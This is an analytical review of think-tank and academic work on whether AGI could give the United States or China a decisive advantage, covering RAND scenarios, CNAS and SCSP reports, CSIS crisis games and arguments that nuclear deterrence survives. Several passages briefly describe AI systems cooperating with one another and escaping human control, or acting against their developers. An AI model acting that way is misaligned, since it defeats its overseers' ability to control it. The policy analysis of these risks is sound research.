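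Other RAND researchers have used mathematical models to examine the choice. Root starts from a simple game about the race to AGI and then adds wonder weapons, which strengthen the incentives to compete and raise the risk of instability. When he also adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control over AI, countries cooperate under some conditions to stop AGI from spreading. Another RAND report treats the choice to speed up as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. These models help show which assumptions matter, but users still have to supply the probabilities.

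### Eight possible futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a longer RAND report, takes the same approach to uncertainty. It describes eight futures after AGI, which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. Several of these futures involve a decisive lead by one country, though the report does not use the term "wonder weapon" or cite Mitre and Predd.

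The RAND researchers sorted possible futures by how many actors lead AGI development and by who gains power from it. They then wrote a short story for each combination and set out the assumptions behind it.

| Scenario | Who leads AGI development | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Companies and laboratories in several countries | The United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and limit rivals' access to chips |
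| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, roughly level | The United States loses its clear economic and military edge |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and private groups | AGI spreads widely and governments lose power |
| The Corked Bottle | Several countries | An accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, which both Washington and Beijing evade |
| The New '90s | The US government and US companies | China falls years behind in using AGI |
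| Authoritarian Advantage | China | AGI strengthens centralized governments while unrest and unemployment weaken the United States |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | AI systems cooperate with one another and escape human control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States | China fears permanent decline and may threaten or use force, perhaps against Taiwan |

The New '90s scenario comes closest to the advantage that Mitre and Predd describe. Pavel and colleagues assume that AI is better at finding weaknesses in computer systems than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of AI development. China gets AGI more than a year after the United States and takes years longer to put it to use, while AI research adds to US military power.

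In the scenario led by a coalition of democracies, defensive uses of AGI keep pace with offensive ones, and the military balance doesn't change suddenly. This assumption about offense and defense accounts for much of the difference between the two scenarios. Pavel and colleagues do not claim to know which scenario is right.

They also don't explain how the United States deals with Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons in the New '90s. They assume that its adversaries are too weak to challenge its leadership. The actual 1990s are a poor guide here, because although the United States was by far the strongest country, Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads and there were limits to what Washington could dictate to it. A repeat of the 1990s would mean American leadership with nuclear deterrence still in place.

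Pavel and colleagues also say it is unclear whether technical leadership would bring a geopolitical advantage, because a close follower might get most of the benefits. In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains influence by leading in putting AGI to commercial use and spreading it through society. That resembles Horowitz's argument more than a race for a secret weapon.

Pavel and colleagues discuss nuclear deterrence only briefly in the report, noting that experts have worried for years about AI's effect on it and citing earlier research. They return to nuclear weapons in Mushroom Cloud Computing, where they compare China to Japan before Pearl Harbor. Japan attacked in 1941 when it faced economic sanctions and expected to grow weaker. Pavel and colleagues think China could be more cautious because, unlike Japan, it has nuclear weapons and close economic ties to the rest of the world. But they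 warn that these restraints might fail if Chinese leaders thought AGI would decide their country's long-term power.

They do not discuss whether China's nuclear forces would survive if the United States had AGI. If Chinese leaders were confident that their forces would survive, they would have less reason to fear that falling behind would put them at America's mercy. The arsenal would reassure them much less if they thought AGI might expose it.

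Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their potential impact and say that they are not predictions. They include unlikely events because, they argue, even a small chance of a catastrophe can deserve a response. That is a good reason to plan for a scenario, but it doesn't help planners decide which one to plan for first. They interviewed 26 people, mainly AI specialists, and acknowledge that this may have given technical questions too much weight. Such a panel is better placed to judge how AI might develop than whether a submarine could stay hidden from it.

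### What the five problems mean for the United States and China

In an August 2025 RAND paper, Michael Chase and William Marcellino applied the five problems to US-China relations. They examined why each government might fight, compete or cooperate. RAND's newsletter summarized their concern as an unwanted war caused by miscalculation or misunderstanding. If either country achieved AGI, the risk of conflict could rise, but that prospect could also give both countries reasons to reduce the danger.

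The two countries have reason to compete over wonder weapons, because the value of such a weapon to one country depends on the other not having it. Systemic shifts also encourage competition, because each country wants to adapt better than the other. Cooperation is easier to justify when AI could help terrorists make weapons or could escape human control, because both countries would suffer. They also share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants.

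Chase and Marcellino conclude that at least some cooperation would probably leave both sides better able to avoid bad outcomes. They don't expect it to happen by itself, and call for careful, deliberate diplomacy. The wonder weapon is the hardest case for their argument, because a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has little reason to slow down unless it can check that the rival is slowing down too. Even then, it might suspect that a laboratory somewhere was still working in secret.

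## CNAS: AGI would still have to be turned into power

Mitre remarked in his testimony that adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS, centers on a similar idea. Stokes argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either the United States or China. The state that had AGI would still need to use it to gain wealth, power and influence, which he thinks could sometimes prove unworkable.

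He argues that AGI must be able to do specific, valuable tasks, and do them at a cost that compares well with other ways of getting the same result. An AGI that designs a brilliant torpedo adds little to a navy's power if an ordinary missile can sink the same ship for less.

Stokes takes AGI as given and works out the consequences through "informed speculation" that draws on international relations and the history of US-China rivalry. This lets him examine the politics without first settling a technical dispute. The main weakness of his argument is that his evidence comes from technologies that people had to put to use themselves, while AGI might do some of that work.

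### Five ways AGI could change the balance of power

Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the competition between the two countries:

- Economic growth: a state with AGI might grow faster and produce more.
- Information: it might gain more influence over what people around the world see and read.
- New military capabilities: it might get weapons or methods that its rival lacks.
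- Misalignment or loss of control: its AGI might act against its developers' intentions on a large scale.
- Political effects: AGI might change politics at home and abroad, for example by weakening social cohesion.

Stokes presents these as ways to lose power as well as gain it. A country whose AGI escaped its control could end up weaker than one that never built AGI. He also recommends programs to soften AGI's effects on society, because a government facing unrest at home would find it harder to use its lead abroad.

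He sets limits on each mechanism. The strength of the economic one depends on how much AGI raises growth. If AGI doubled a country's growth rate from 2.5 to 5 percent a year, its economy would be about 5 percent larger after two years than it would otherwise have been, and about 27 percent larger after ten. The gain would be large, but a rival would have years to respond. If AGI instead raised growth to 30 percent a year, as some AI writers think possible, the economy would be about 60 percent larger after two years.

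### New military capabilities

Stokes names no weapons in his summary of the military mechanism, but a Bulgarian news story about the report gives an example. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* ("Adviser to Obama"), he considers a surprise breakthrough that brings a Chinese company close to AGI, which could then help create advanced tools for offensive cyberattacks. These tools would only be better than today's, whereas Mitre's wonder weapon, also a cyber weapon, would have disabled all retaliation in cyberspace.

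Such tools would easily meet Stokes's cost condition, because copying software is cheap. Their value is less clear. Dir.bg quotes him as writing that cyberattacks to sabotage a rival's AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, because states already treat cyberattacks, to some extent, as normal behavior short of war. If he is right, rivals can tolerate a good deal of hacking, which makes cyberattacks easier to use but less likely to force a rival to give in.

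The summary and introduction of *Superpowers and AGI* do not mention nuclear forces or a disarming strike. Stokes had written about nuclear forces 18 months earlier in *Averting AI Armageddon*, with three co-authors. The dominance he doubts in *Superpowers and AGI* is geopolitical, a looser idea than strategic dominance over a nuclear-armed rival.

His argument applies even more strongly to nuclear forces than to the economy. If AGI produced half the growth its owner hoped for, the owner would still be richer, but an attacker that destroyed half of a rival's missiles would still face retaliation from the other half. The attacker could test a sensor or an interceptor in advance, but it couldn't test a full disarming strike without starting a war.

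Two Perry World House essays support Stokes. *The Path of Most Resistance* describes AGI as a "non-kinetic" innovation, meaning that it does not itself physically destroy anything, and argues that it could cause strategic surprise only if armed forces integrate its applications into their capabilities. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that even a state with a wonder weapon would face limits on turning military strength into the political results it wants, and that the weapon might make some of those limits worse.

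The United States had something close to a wonder weapon from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. But the United States was slow to turn the invention into a large force, and had built only about a dozen bombs by 1947. Its monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948.

### From neither state having AGI to both having it

Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp of it, then only one has it, and finally both have it. He warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if nobody can observe its arrival. Governments would then have to make decisions without knowing which phase they were in.

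Stokes is cautious even about saying that both states are already in the race. He interprets China's approach through four "lenses" and concludes that the truth is a messy mix of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority there, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian newspaper's account of the report, adds that China's latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths toward AGI. Stokes also points to Chinese investment in robotics and "embodied AI" (AI that acts in the physical world), which some researchers consider another possible route to AGI.

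A government would also find it hard to tell when its rival was close to AGI. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports that Stokes considers AI harder to monitor in many respects than a nuclear program. AGI requires chips, data centers, electricity, software and skilled staff, all of which have civilian uses, so finding them does not prove there is a secret project. Stokes wants Washington to develop better ways to track these inputs and measure how capable the leading systems are.

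Stokes lists possible US responses if China were ahead, in order of increasing risk: pursuing diplomacy, speeding up US work, gathering intelligence, acquiring the Chinese technology, and attacking China's AI systems with cyber operations or bombs. He considers bombing the most dangerous choice and doubts that it would work, because AGI might run on scattered infrastructure or be easy to copy and move. After a newspaper headline suggested otherwise, he clarified on X that analyzing a military strike did not mean recommending one. He does propose an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene.

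Stokes more directly recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. For decades, he says, US intelligence agencies have not been organized to collect technological secrets systematically. His recommendation fits his view of power, since stealing AGI makes sense if the state that is behind would still be strong and safe enough to catch up. If a state with AGI could dominate its rivals within weeks, the theft would probably come too late.

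Once both countries had AGI, the advantage would depend entirely on which of them used it better.

### A bolder forecast from the same think tank

In April 2025, 16 months before Stokes's report, CNAS published a much bolder claim about military AI. Bill Drexel wrote in *Promethean Rivalry* that using AI across all military operations promises to revolutionize warfare "even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons."

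Drexel's reason is that AI has more uses than nuclear weapons, which states have largely confined to deterrence. AI can improve everything from logistics to autonomous weapons. He adds that both Washington and Beijing see AI as potentially decisive for future military advantage.

Drexel's comparison is about how widely AI would change warfare, not whether it would let its owner disarm a nuclear power.

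Drexel writes mainly about AI as it is already developing, and he thinks "theoretical superintelligences" may never exist. He expects progress to be fast by historical standards but incremental, taking years rather than months. Even the bolder CNAS report therefore doesn't predict the sudden breakthrough that defines a wonder weapon.

The two reports differ more clearly in their advice. Drexel argues that the United States must pursue "decisive technical superiority" over China. He expects little cooperation from Beijing and fears that near-equal capabilities would lead both countries to lower their standards on dangerous uses of AI. He thinks superiority would let Washington shape how the world uses the technology. Stokes recommends balancing long-term AI bets against near-term ones. This follows from his argument, since a country that spent everything on reaching AGI might neglect AI it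 could already use.

Some of Drexel's own evidence suggests that superiority would be hard to keep. He notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived and gave way to a decades-long stalemate. He also says less advanced countries can easily adapt new AI tools for the battlefield, which limits US and Chinese influence over how those tools are used. He warns that a narrow focus on technical superiority could harm the development of strategic capabilities and waste diplomatic opportunities.

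Drexel was already a former fellow when CNAS hosted a panel on his report. Other CNAS writers have also been more guarded. In a commentary first published in The Dispatch, CNAS (2025) called for humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of its work on China, includes a report in which Daniel Remler asks officials to stop thinking in terms of an "AI race" and judge the absolute risks that Chinese systems pose. Drexel's and Stokes's reports differ on how much a lead matters.

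### Where AGI might remove the bottleneck

Stokes's argument is strongest for weapons that need factories, long tests and trained crews, such as missile defense. Suppose a new system normally takes ten years, with four for research and design and six for testing, manufacturing and training. AGI that did the research and design ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 years. If it also made the other work three times faster, the total would be 2.4 years. Just over half of the saving would come from the physical and organizational work, which AGI cannot do as easily as it writes software or designs parts.

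Aschenbrenner expects AGI's successors to do the physical work too. In Situational Awareness, he writes that rapidly multiplying robot factories would give the leader "production capacity to dominate in pure materiel" as well as better technology. If robots could build more robots and factories, manufacturing would become less of a bottleneck each time production doubled. The first factories would still need land, machines, minerals and electricity from the existing economy.

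The country that builds AGI first may not be the one best prepared to use it in factories. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion piece, makes this case about the economy, arguing that the advantage comes from spreading AI through industry. It puts the American lead in the most advanced AI models at only two to three months. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024 and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. These figures do not show that China could make better weapons, but if manufacturing is the bottleneck, the United States could reach AGI first and still be slower to turn it into military power.

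If Pimpale is right that AI could take over weapons design and paperwork, countries could turn AGI into power faster even before robots became good at building weapons. But even he expects the leading country to need two to five years to escape mutual deterrence.

Even if AGI also sped up training and planning, officers would still have to trust the system, legislatures fund the weapons, and allies allow the weapons on their bases. People may make these decisions slowly even when AGI quickly gives them good advice. They might move faster if they believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

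Stokes's argument is weakest for cyber weapons, which need no factories. An attacker would still need access to the target and a plan for exploiting the damage, but a fleet of interceptors would require much more.

A country that is behind is not protected just because AGI takes a long time to turn into weapons. If a rival reached AGI two years after the leader and both countries needed the same time to turn it into missile defenses, the leader would have working defenses two years before the rival, whether the work took 2.4 years or 6.4. The longer period helps the rival only if it uses the time. It could steal the technology, as Stokes advises Washington to do, or build more missiles of a kind it already knows how to make. Both responses depend on noticing what the leader is doing, which Stokes expects to be difficult.

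The country under threat may also be slow to adapt. In a paper on its website about international security, OpenAI supposes that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that the next decade brings a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines, each meant to serve for decades. Before the last one first deployed, the science of undersea sensing would be fifty years past where it was expected to be when that submarine retired. According to the paper, the United States has no structures, culture or experience to prepare it for a century of military science every decade.

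This scenario partly supports Stokes, since a navy would struggle to put so much new science to use. But the submarines' owner would also struggle to adapt, because it would have committed money and shipyards to boats designed for older detection technology. Slow adoption would protect those submarines only if the attacker took longer to build and deploy new sensors than the defender took to change its fleet.

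## SCSP and CSIS: winning the race, and deterrence with ordinary AI

Stokes focuses mainly on what a state could do with AGI once it had it. SCSP wants the United States to reach AGI before China. In its January 2025 AGI memo, SCSP promised that decisive action would "secure dominance for the next century". The CSIS researchers who study AI and crises have written mainly about much less capable systems, and they assume that both sides can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

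### What SCSP thinks the winner would gain

The dominance that SCSP describes is mostly economic. It calls AGI the next general-purpose technology, one that changes how work is done across an economy, as electricity did. SCSP argues that the United States led in mechanization, electrification and digital technology, and must lead in AGI too. It does not estimate how much richer or stronger the leader would become, or define a decisive advantage.

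SCSP also does not mention nuclear retaliation in the memo, or discuss whether nuclear forces would survive an attack by a state with AGI. It cites the atomic bomb only as an example of successful government research. Nor does it indicate whether a century of dominance would mean the power to disarm rivals or something like the economic leadership the United States had during the Cold War, when it faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

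SCSP compared the United States and China on current technology, national ambition and infrastructure. The United States led on technology. Its private investment in AI was almost nine times China's in 2023, and it had half of the world's largest data centers. China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022. It also had two research institutes openly working toward AGI, while the US government had no program by that name. SCSP concluded that the Chinese system was better organized for the race, though Stokes later questioned how central AGI was to China's plans.

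### A government program to win

SCSP's main recommendation is that the government fund several "moonshot" programs at once, modeled on the Manhattan Project. A six-month steering committee of scientists and technologists would report directly to the president. SCSP also wants a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general, and a national infrastructure bank that would offer cheap loans for power and data centers.

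SCSP thought the United States could afford several moonshots because AGI, unlike the space race, "is not a pure hardware game". Corporate spending since then makes this doubtful. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion. A government program to match even one of them would be very expensive.

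SCSP also wants the National Security Council to prepare ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals have turned into weapons against the United States, such as systems for making biological weapons, launching cyberattacks and spreading propaganda. This is narrower than a plan to attack any rival that gets ahead, but SCSP doesn't explain who would decide that a system had become a weapon. That could be hard to judge, because the same AGI might run a hospital network and write malicious software.

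It also doesn't discuss how a nuclear-armed rival would respond to such an attack. The response would probably depend on the method, as Stokes's contrast between hacking and bombing suggests. Two months later, Eric Schmidt co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which discusses both sabotage and threats to nuclear forces.

### Why a lost lead might be hard to recover

Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's chief executive, co-founded the organization with Schmidt. SCSP's *Cover Letter from the CEO*, which introduces its roadmap for the Trump administration, claims that decisions made in the next few years will determine geopolitics "for decades to come". SCSP regards the years to 2030 as the critical period.

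Starting late is risky because power plants, data centers and chip factories take years to build, so a government that waits until a rival has AGI can't quickly buy what it lacks. Institutions also take time to build. SCSP points out that the Reagan administration was already thinking about cyber attack and defense, but that the country organized for cyberwarfare too late. Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computer systems in 1984, and US Cyber Command didn't begin work until 2010.

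Aschenbrenner's argument about automated research would strengthen SCSP's case, though the memo does not use it. Suppose one country is a year ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research three times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point a year later, the leader has made three years' worth of progress at the old speed. The rival's research then speeds up too, so it remains one year behind, but the difference in what the two countries' systems can do is three times as large. To close that gap, the rival has to work faster than the leader, copy the leader's results or find a better method.

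Some of SCSP's own evidence suggests that copying and better methods can help a rival catch up. It notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model reportedly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o, released only seven months earlier, even though American companies had far more money. SCSP recommends export controls on source code, chip designs and training data, as well as tighter security at companies and universities. These measures make sense only if a rival could otherwise catch up by acquiring American technology.

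Britain's history also partly supports SCSP's argument. Britain led the world in steam power and factory production, then lost its industrial lead to the United States and Germany in the late nineteenth century and never regained it. This fits SCSP's warning that a lost lead is hard to recover. But it also shows that a country can lose a very large lead, which makes a century of dominance hard to promise.

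In May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner published his essays, SCSP published a report arguing for a national technology strategy. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the report with the essays and concludes that fairly mainstream discussions of technology and national security were already moving in a similar direction. SCSP and Aschenbrenner both call for a large national effort, but only Aschenbrenner claims that the winner could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent.

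More recently, SCSP has put more emphasis on using AI. None of the reports featured on its website in October 2026 has AGI in its title, and their subjects include the spread of open AI models, electric vehicles and the US Army's officers. In preliminary findings published that month, its robotics commission says America must turn its lead in AI into an ability to build and use robots on a large scale. Stokes makes a similar point, that a country has to turn AGI into power.

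### How CSIS tested AI in a nuclear crisis

CSIS's Futures Lab, directed by Benjamin Jensen, ran two crisis games in early 2023 to test whether AI makes leaders more likely to escalate. Writers on AI and war had often warned that it would, mostly based on literature reviews and hypothetical scenarios. CSIS reported the results for 29 players, all experienced national security professionals, in *Algorithmic Stability*.

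The players advised a fictional country called Green State. Its rival, Purple State, had a maritime dispute with Green's ally, Orange State. Both Green and Purple had a second-strike nuclear capability. CSIS used invented countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China or Russia.

The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same information about the crisis, except about Purple's use of AI. One group knew how much AI Purple used in its military and intelligence agencies. The other knew that Purple used AI but not how far it had built AI into its decision-making. Purple's moves followed a script in which the crisis got worse whatever the players did.

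The game had three rounds:

- In the first, each player chose three responses to the crisis from a list of 24. The list had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options, ranked from mild to severe.
- In the second, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State. Half got through, and four of Green's military advisers died. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network to target, such as its sensors, its communications or its weapons.
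- In the third, Purple used conventional weapons against Green itself, hitting early-warning radars, intelligence satellites, bomber bases and ports that supported submarines. It also threatened to use nuclear weapons.

After each military response, players rated the risk of escalation on a six-point scale that ran from no risk to a large nuclear attack on civilians.

The AI in the games was the kind of machine learning that armed forces already use or plan to use, which is far from AGI. It helped people process intelligence, watch for attacks and choose targets, but people still made the decisions. CSIS's scenario gave both countries a second-strike capability, so the games cannot show whether AI could take that capability away.

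### What the players did

Over 60 percent of players in each group responded to the first crisis by combining several kinds of pressure, and nobody relied on military options alone. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how severe their responses were, which parts of Purple's network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

The two groups differed in some details. In the first round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest responses ten times, compared with four times for the others, because they thought Purple's systems would notice a weak signal. Players who did not know about it chose more responses of medium severity, to test how Purple would react.

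The only statistically significant difference came in the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and those who didn't chose harsher but still non-nuclear ones. The second group argued that a strong response would prevent a longer war and make up for their lack of information. CSIS concluded that countries may escalate to find out what a rival's AI can do, and that intelligence about a rival's algorithms will be important in future crises.

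If Stokes is right that governments will struggle to tell how close a rival is to AGI, their leaders would be in a similar position to the players who lacked this information. The game suggests that these leaders might strike harder with conventional weapons. But the players worried about how Purple's algorithms would interpret their actions, whereas leaders who feared that a rival's AGI could find all their submarines would have a much stronger reason to act quickly.

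The results are suggestive at best because CSIS had so few players, 14 or 15 per group if the groups were equal in size. A study that small would usually detect a difference only if it were about one standard deviation, which is the typical variation among players in the same group. It could easily miss a smaller effect, so finding no significant difference isn't good evidence that there was none.

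The third-round result could also be due to chance. CSIS reported six statistical comparisons between the groups, and one was significant. Even if knowing about Purple's AI had no effect, six independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false positive about 26 percent of the time.

CSIS says its findings go against the view that AI is inherently likely to cause escalation. The design cannot support such a broad claim, because both groups faced a rival that used AI. Testing that view would require a third group whose rival had no AI. CSIS acknowledges that future games should include such a group, along with more players and more people from outside the United States.

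### Why people may matter more than algorithms

The best support for CSIS's view comes from the players' discussions. The players saw the crisis as a contest between leaders and looked for ways to talk to the other side. Many worried that Purple's AI might mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack, so they wanted diplomats to explain what Green was doing. If leaders explain their actions this way in a real crisis, they can correct some of the mistakes algorithms make.

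People's choices also affect how well a rival's AI works. Players pointed out that an attack on Purple's communications could leave its algorithms with outdated information, so they would give worse advice. CSIS warns against blinding a nuclear rival, partly because the Soviet Union built the "dead hand", a fast, automated system for launching nuclear weapons. CSIS wants governments to agree to limit attacks on the systems rivals use to process information and make decisions, and to discuss those limits before a crisis over Taiwan.

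CSIS is less convincing when it argues that AI would be unlikely to mistake a crisis for a war. It reasons that wars are rare and reconnaissance is common, so a system trained on past data would normally treat an increase in reconnaissance as routine. But governments build warning systems to catch rare events, and they can set a system to raise the alarm more readily if they think missing an attack would be worse than a false alarm.

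CSIS also expects that no senior leader would hand over every decision to an algorithm in a crisis, but a leader who keeps the final decision can still trust a machine too much. Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student in robotics at MIT, discusses this problem in *On the Horizon* by Ahmed, Badu and colleagues (2025), the volume from CSIS's nuclear project. People who supervise reliable machines tend to stop checking them, and are then slow to notice the rare failure. Fishberg cites crashes of self-driving cars and American Patriot missile batteries firing on friendly aircraft.

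Fishberg argues that nuclear command and control needs guarantees about a system's worst-case performance, not just good average performance. He gives the example of a good GPS receiver, which is accurate to within three meters 95 percent of the time. That is fine for finding a street but not for keeping a driverless car in its lane. Engineers can measure and calculate the error in GPS, but they can't yet do the same for most modern AI. He says mathematical proofs of reliability are becoming possible for some kinds.

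Later work by the Futures Lab also gives leaders a reason to be careful with AI advice. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, tested eight large language models. All of them recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. The same model might therefore give an American president more escalatory advice than it would give a Chinese leader facing a similar problem. The researchers recommend that governments test models for such biases before using them.

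### What CSIS has written about AGI

AGI gets little attention in the CSIS work on AI and nuclear weapons. No chapter title in *On the Horizon* includes the term. Fishberg mentions AGI once, saying that language models may stop improving before they reach it and that nobody can honestly claim to know AI's limits. Other contributors discuss specific weapons that could affect nuclear stability, including a new American missile interceptor and non-nuclear strategic weapons.

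The Futures Lab has also concentrated on other subjects. In March 2026, CSIS's web page for its AI research, *AI and the Future of Conflict*, listed ten recent publications, none with AGI in its title. Their subjects included peace plans for Ukraine, information operations and ways to test AI models.

*AI and Grand Strategy*, by Jensen and Columbia University's Erica Lonergan, comes closest of the publications on that list to the question of dominance. It recommends a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would avoid unnecessary wars and rely more on diplomacy and trade. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "restraint" more specifically, to mean a US effort to show that the country would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

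Lonergan and Jensen say China's pursuit of AI dominance is "not an existential threat" because US nuclear deterrence and Russia's relative decline keep the United States secure. They expect a world with several centers of power, and compare AI to nuclear weapons in this respect. Like SCSP, they want the United States to invest heavily in AI, data centers and energy, but they are more doubtful about trade restrictions against China. China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 percent of its rare earth minerals, both of which are needed to build AI hardware, and it recently showed it could restrict exports in response to a trade dispute.

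CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* web page, by contrast, opens with a claim much closer to SCSP's, that the race for AI dominance will decide who shapes the global order over the coming century.

Lonergan and Jensen say a gap between the United States and a rival matters if it is large enough to undermine American security. Their main test is whether an AI-powered China would fundamentally threaten the US homeland, and a Chinese system that could disable American nuclear forces would clearly meet it. They do not use the term AGI or consider whether AI could do this, so their confidence that the United States can live with a powerful Chinese AI program depends on nuclear deterrence continuing to work.

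## The case, published by RAND, that nuclear deterrence survives AGI

Lonergan and Jensen assume that American nuclear forces will keep deterring China. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, defends that kind of assumption in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of the September 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues. He responds to the claim that AI or AGI will change war as much as nuclear weapons did. He found the claim made too often to cite every instance, but his examples include Aschenbrenner's essays, *Superintelligence Strategy* and Drexel's report for CNAS.

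Fearon expects AGI to have large effects on armies, economies and societies, but he doubts it would let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival or force one to give way on something it considers vital.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, took a similar view in an essay for Foreign Affairs magazine. They explained it at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. They are less certain than Fearon, particularly about what would happen if AI improved very quickly.

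### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares a conflict between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side can bid by running a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons, and a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. A state losing on the battlefield can keep bidding as long as some of its nuclear weapons survive.

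Winter-Levy gives Russia as an example. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and US conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited influence over Moscow on the issues Russian leaders care about most, because they can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

Fearon argues that AGI would undermine nuclear deterrence only if it provided a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defense. In his view, better drones or faster economic growth would make a state stronger but would not be enough.

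The auction does not prevent limited conquests. For example, Fearon thinks better targeting from AGI could help China disable US forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. So a government could lose a great deal to a rival with AGI even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence.

### Limits on what AGI could do

Fearon thinks arguments about AGI can become like Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He works through a few such arguments to show how.

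In the first round, AGI breaks into a rival's nuclear command system, so the rival disconnects it from outside networks. AGI then blackmails or brainwashes the people who operate it. Fearon isn't sure what a government could do about that, but he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among its five biggest problems. In another round, AGI builds a perfect missile shield, and the rival smuggles small nuclear bombs into the country the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon writes that it would be remarkable if AGI could catch every smuggler too.

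He objects that such a debate can't guide policy. If people may assume any capability that the laws of physics allow, they can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational response would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, immediately and by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Anyone who recommends racing is therefore assuming that AGI has limits, and should say what they are.

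Fearon suggests that AGI will not break the laws of physics, for example by traveling faster than light. This limit rules out very little, since the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that Pimpale describes would all obey those laws.

AGI also can't predict a random choice. If a general flips a coin in private to decide where to attack, AGI can't know the location before the order goes out. Randomness protects plans better than it protects weapons. The crew of a mobile launcher could pick each hiding place by coin flip, but an adversary with a satellite that could follow the launcher continuously would not need to predict where it was going.

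Fearon thinks complexity will also keep AGI from predicting whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028, just as it would keep AGI from predicting months ahead whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day. Nobody could collect enough information, and the number of interactions that might change the outcome grows rapidly the further ahead one looks.

But a disarming strike might take less than an hour, and weather forecasts for the next hour are quite good, partly because forecasters can check past forecasts against the actual weather. An attacker has no earlier disarming strikes to check its forecast against, which is a better reason to doubt that forecast than complexity alone.

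Fearon's last limit is that even if AGI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people with conflicting interests would still have to make thousands of small decisions about factories, training and tactics. Stokes makes a similar argument.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker must find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers that may be hidden or in the air, and buried stores of spare weapons, all at about the same time. Each task depends on sensors, missiles and people. Automating the people's work would require more hardware and software, which can also fail. Fearon puts the number of uncertain steps in the thousands.

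The attacker can test many parts of the attack but never the whole, so Fearon can't see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Better simulations might improve the estimate or make it more misleading, and it would be very hard to tell which.

Suppose a strike has 1,000 essential steps that succeed or fail independently. For a 95 percent chance that all of them work, each step can fail only about once in 20,000 attempts. To be 95 percent confident that a step is that reliable, the attacker would have to test it about 60,000 times without a failure.

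Backups make this easier. If two independent systems could each perform a step, and each worked 99 percent of the time, both would fail only once in 10,000 attempts. The whole strike would then succeed about 90 percent of the time, so mechanical failures may be less of an obstacle than the number of steps suggests. But backups don't help when one mistake affects every system. For example, the attacker might believe that the rival has five submarines at sea when it has six, and not discover the mistake until the sixth fired.

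Lalwani asks how a president would react to hearing that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons, and seen through every decoy, with complete certainty. A president who believed this would still have to act on it by ordering an attack with hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war would look like, while nobody knows how bad life would be if a rival won the race to AGI. He expects leaders to give more weight to the familiar danger.

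Both men's arguments about complexity draw on Edward Geist of RAND, who thinks combining the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

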